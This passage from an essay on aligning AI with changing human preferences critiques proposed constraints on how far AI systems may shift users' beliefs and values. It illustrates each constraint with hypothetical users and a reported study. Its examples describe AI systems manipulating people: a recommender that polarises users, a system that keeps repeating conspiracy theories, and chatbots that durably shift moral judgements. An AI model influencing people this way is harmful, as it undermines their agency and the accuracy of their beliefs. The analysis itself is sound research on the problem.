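$$\Delta_t = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \leq B, \qquad \Delta_t \leq \delta_{\max}$$

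Suppose we code natural Bob as 0 and influenced Bob as 1, and the baseline is to do nothing. Each step he spends as a believer uses 1 unit of the budget $B$, so a budget of 3 allows him three such steps and Diana three energised steps. The constraint can't distinguish the two cases, because it measures only how far people move.

$\Delta_t$ can also miss influence entirely. For example, a recommender might push each user to the political left or right at random. The average view stays the same, so $\Delta_t$ is zero, even though the recommender has changed everyone's views. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares whole probability distributions, this would count as influence.

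Epistemic integrity does distinguish Bob from Diana, because conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate and nudges need not affect Diana's. But it prohibits only new errors. If Bob already believes the theories when he starts using the system, it could keep repeating them without making his beliefs any worse. Kanwal and Tran say a system may also help reduce errors where there is reliable evidence, but the constraint doesn't require it.

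The limit on regret failed to protect Bob, and it could also allow other kinds of lasting influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, chatbots moved some people towards stricter moral judgements and others towards more lenient ones. Both shifts lasted at least two weeks and grew. If people judge what happened to them by their new standards, the limit could allow both a system that made them stricter and one that made them more lenient.

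To use the five constraints, a designer would have to set $B$, $\delta_{\max}$ and the limits on conflict and regret, and choose a measure of distance, a definition of factual error and a baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose present course involves addiction or violence, because protecting that person's agency may require intervening.

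Within these limits, the system is supposed to maximise the person's "true experienced well-being", which includes both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. This again assumes a true reward function and raises the question of how to combine its parts. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that alignment "becomes underdetermined without further normative commitments" about which changes are improvements.

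*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes to stop using preferences as the target. A general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. Such an assistant would help someone with a hard choice like Derek's make an informed decision, without claiming to know which life is better. This is an attractive addition to the original example, where the system can only encourage Derek or do nothing, but the way the assistant describes a poet's life could still determine his choice. Under the proposal, assistants should also let people's values grow in acceptable ways, and somebody has to decide which ways are acceptable.

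### When knowledge is enough

The difficulty is inherent in any model that contains only reward functions and their dynamics. When the reward functions favour different policies, choosing a policy requires a further rule from outside the model, however precise the estimates are.

Learning more about a person could help in some cases. A researcher could discover Bob's false beliefs or Diana's wish to be more energetic, and either discovery could end the disagreement or make it much easier to judge. Carroll and colleagues have not shown how many real cases are like these and how many are like Derek's.

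Knowing a person's reward functions is enough to choose a policy when they all favour the same one. Suppose a patient scores a reminder to take her medicine at 5 when calm and 1 when anxious, and scores no reminder at 0 in both states. If the system's only choice at each step is whether to remind her, it should remind her each time. It doesn't need to know which state she is in or how she moves between them.

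Even this relies on Carroll and colleagues' value judgement that a system should respect what all her selves want rather than try to move her into a state with higher scores. Unanimity also depends on whose reward functions we include. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that people's preferences can adapt to oppressive surroundings. Someone who has never had the chance to study might be content without it in every state of mind they could reach. All their reward functions would then agree, but even if we knew this for certain, we could still doubt that leaving them as they are is best.
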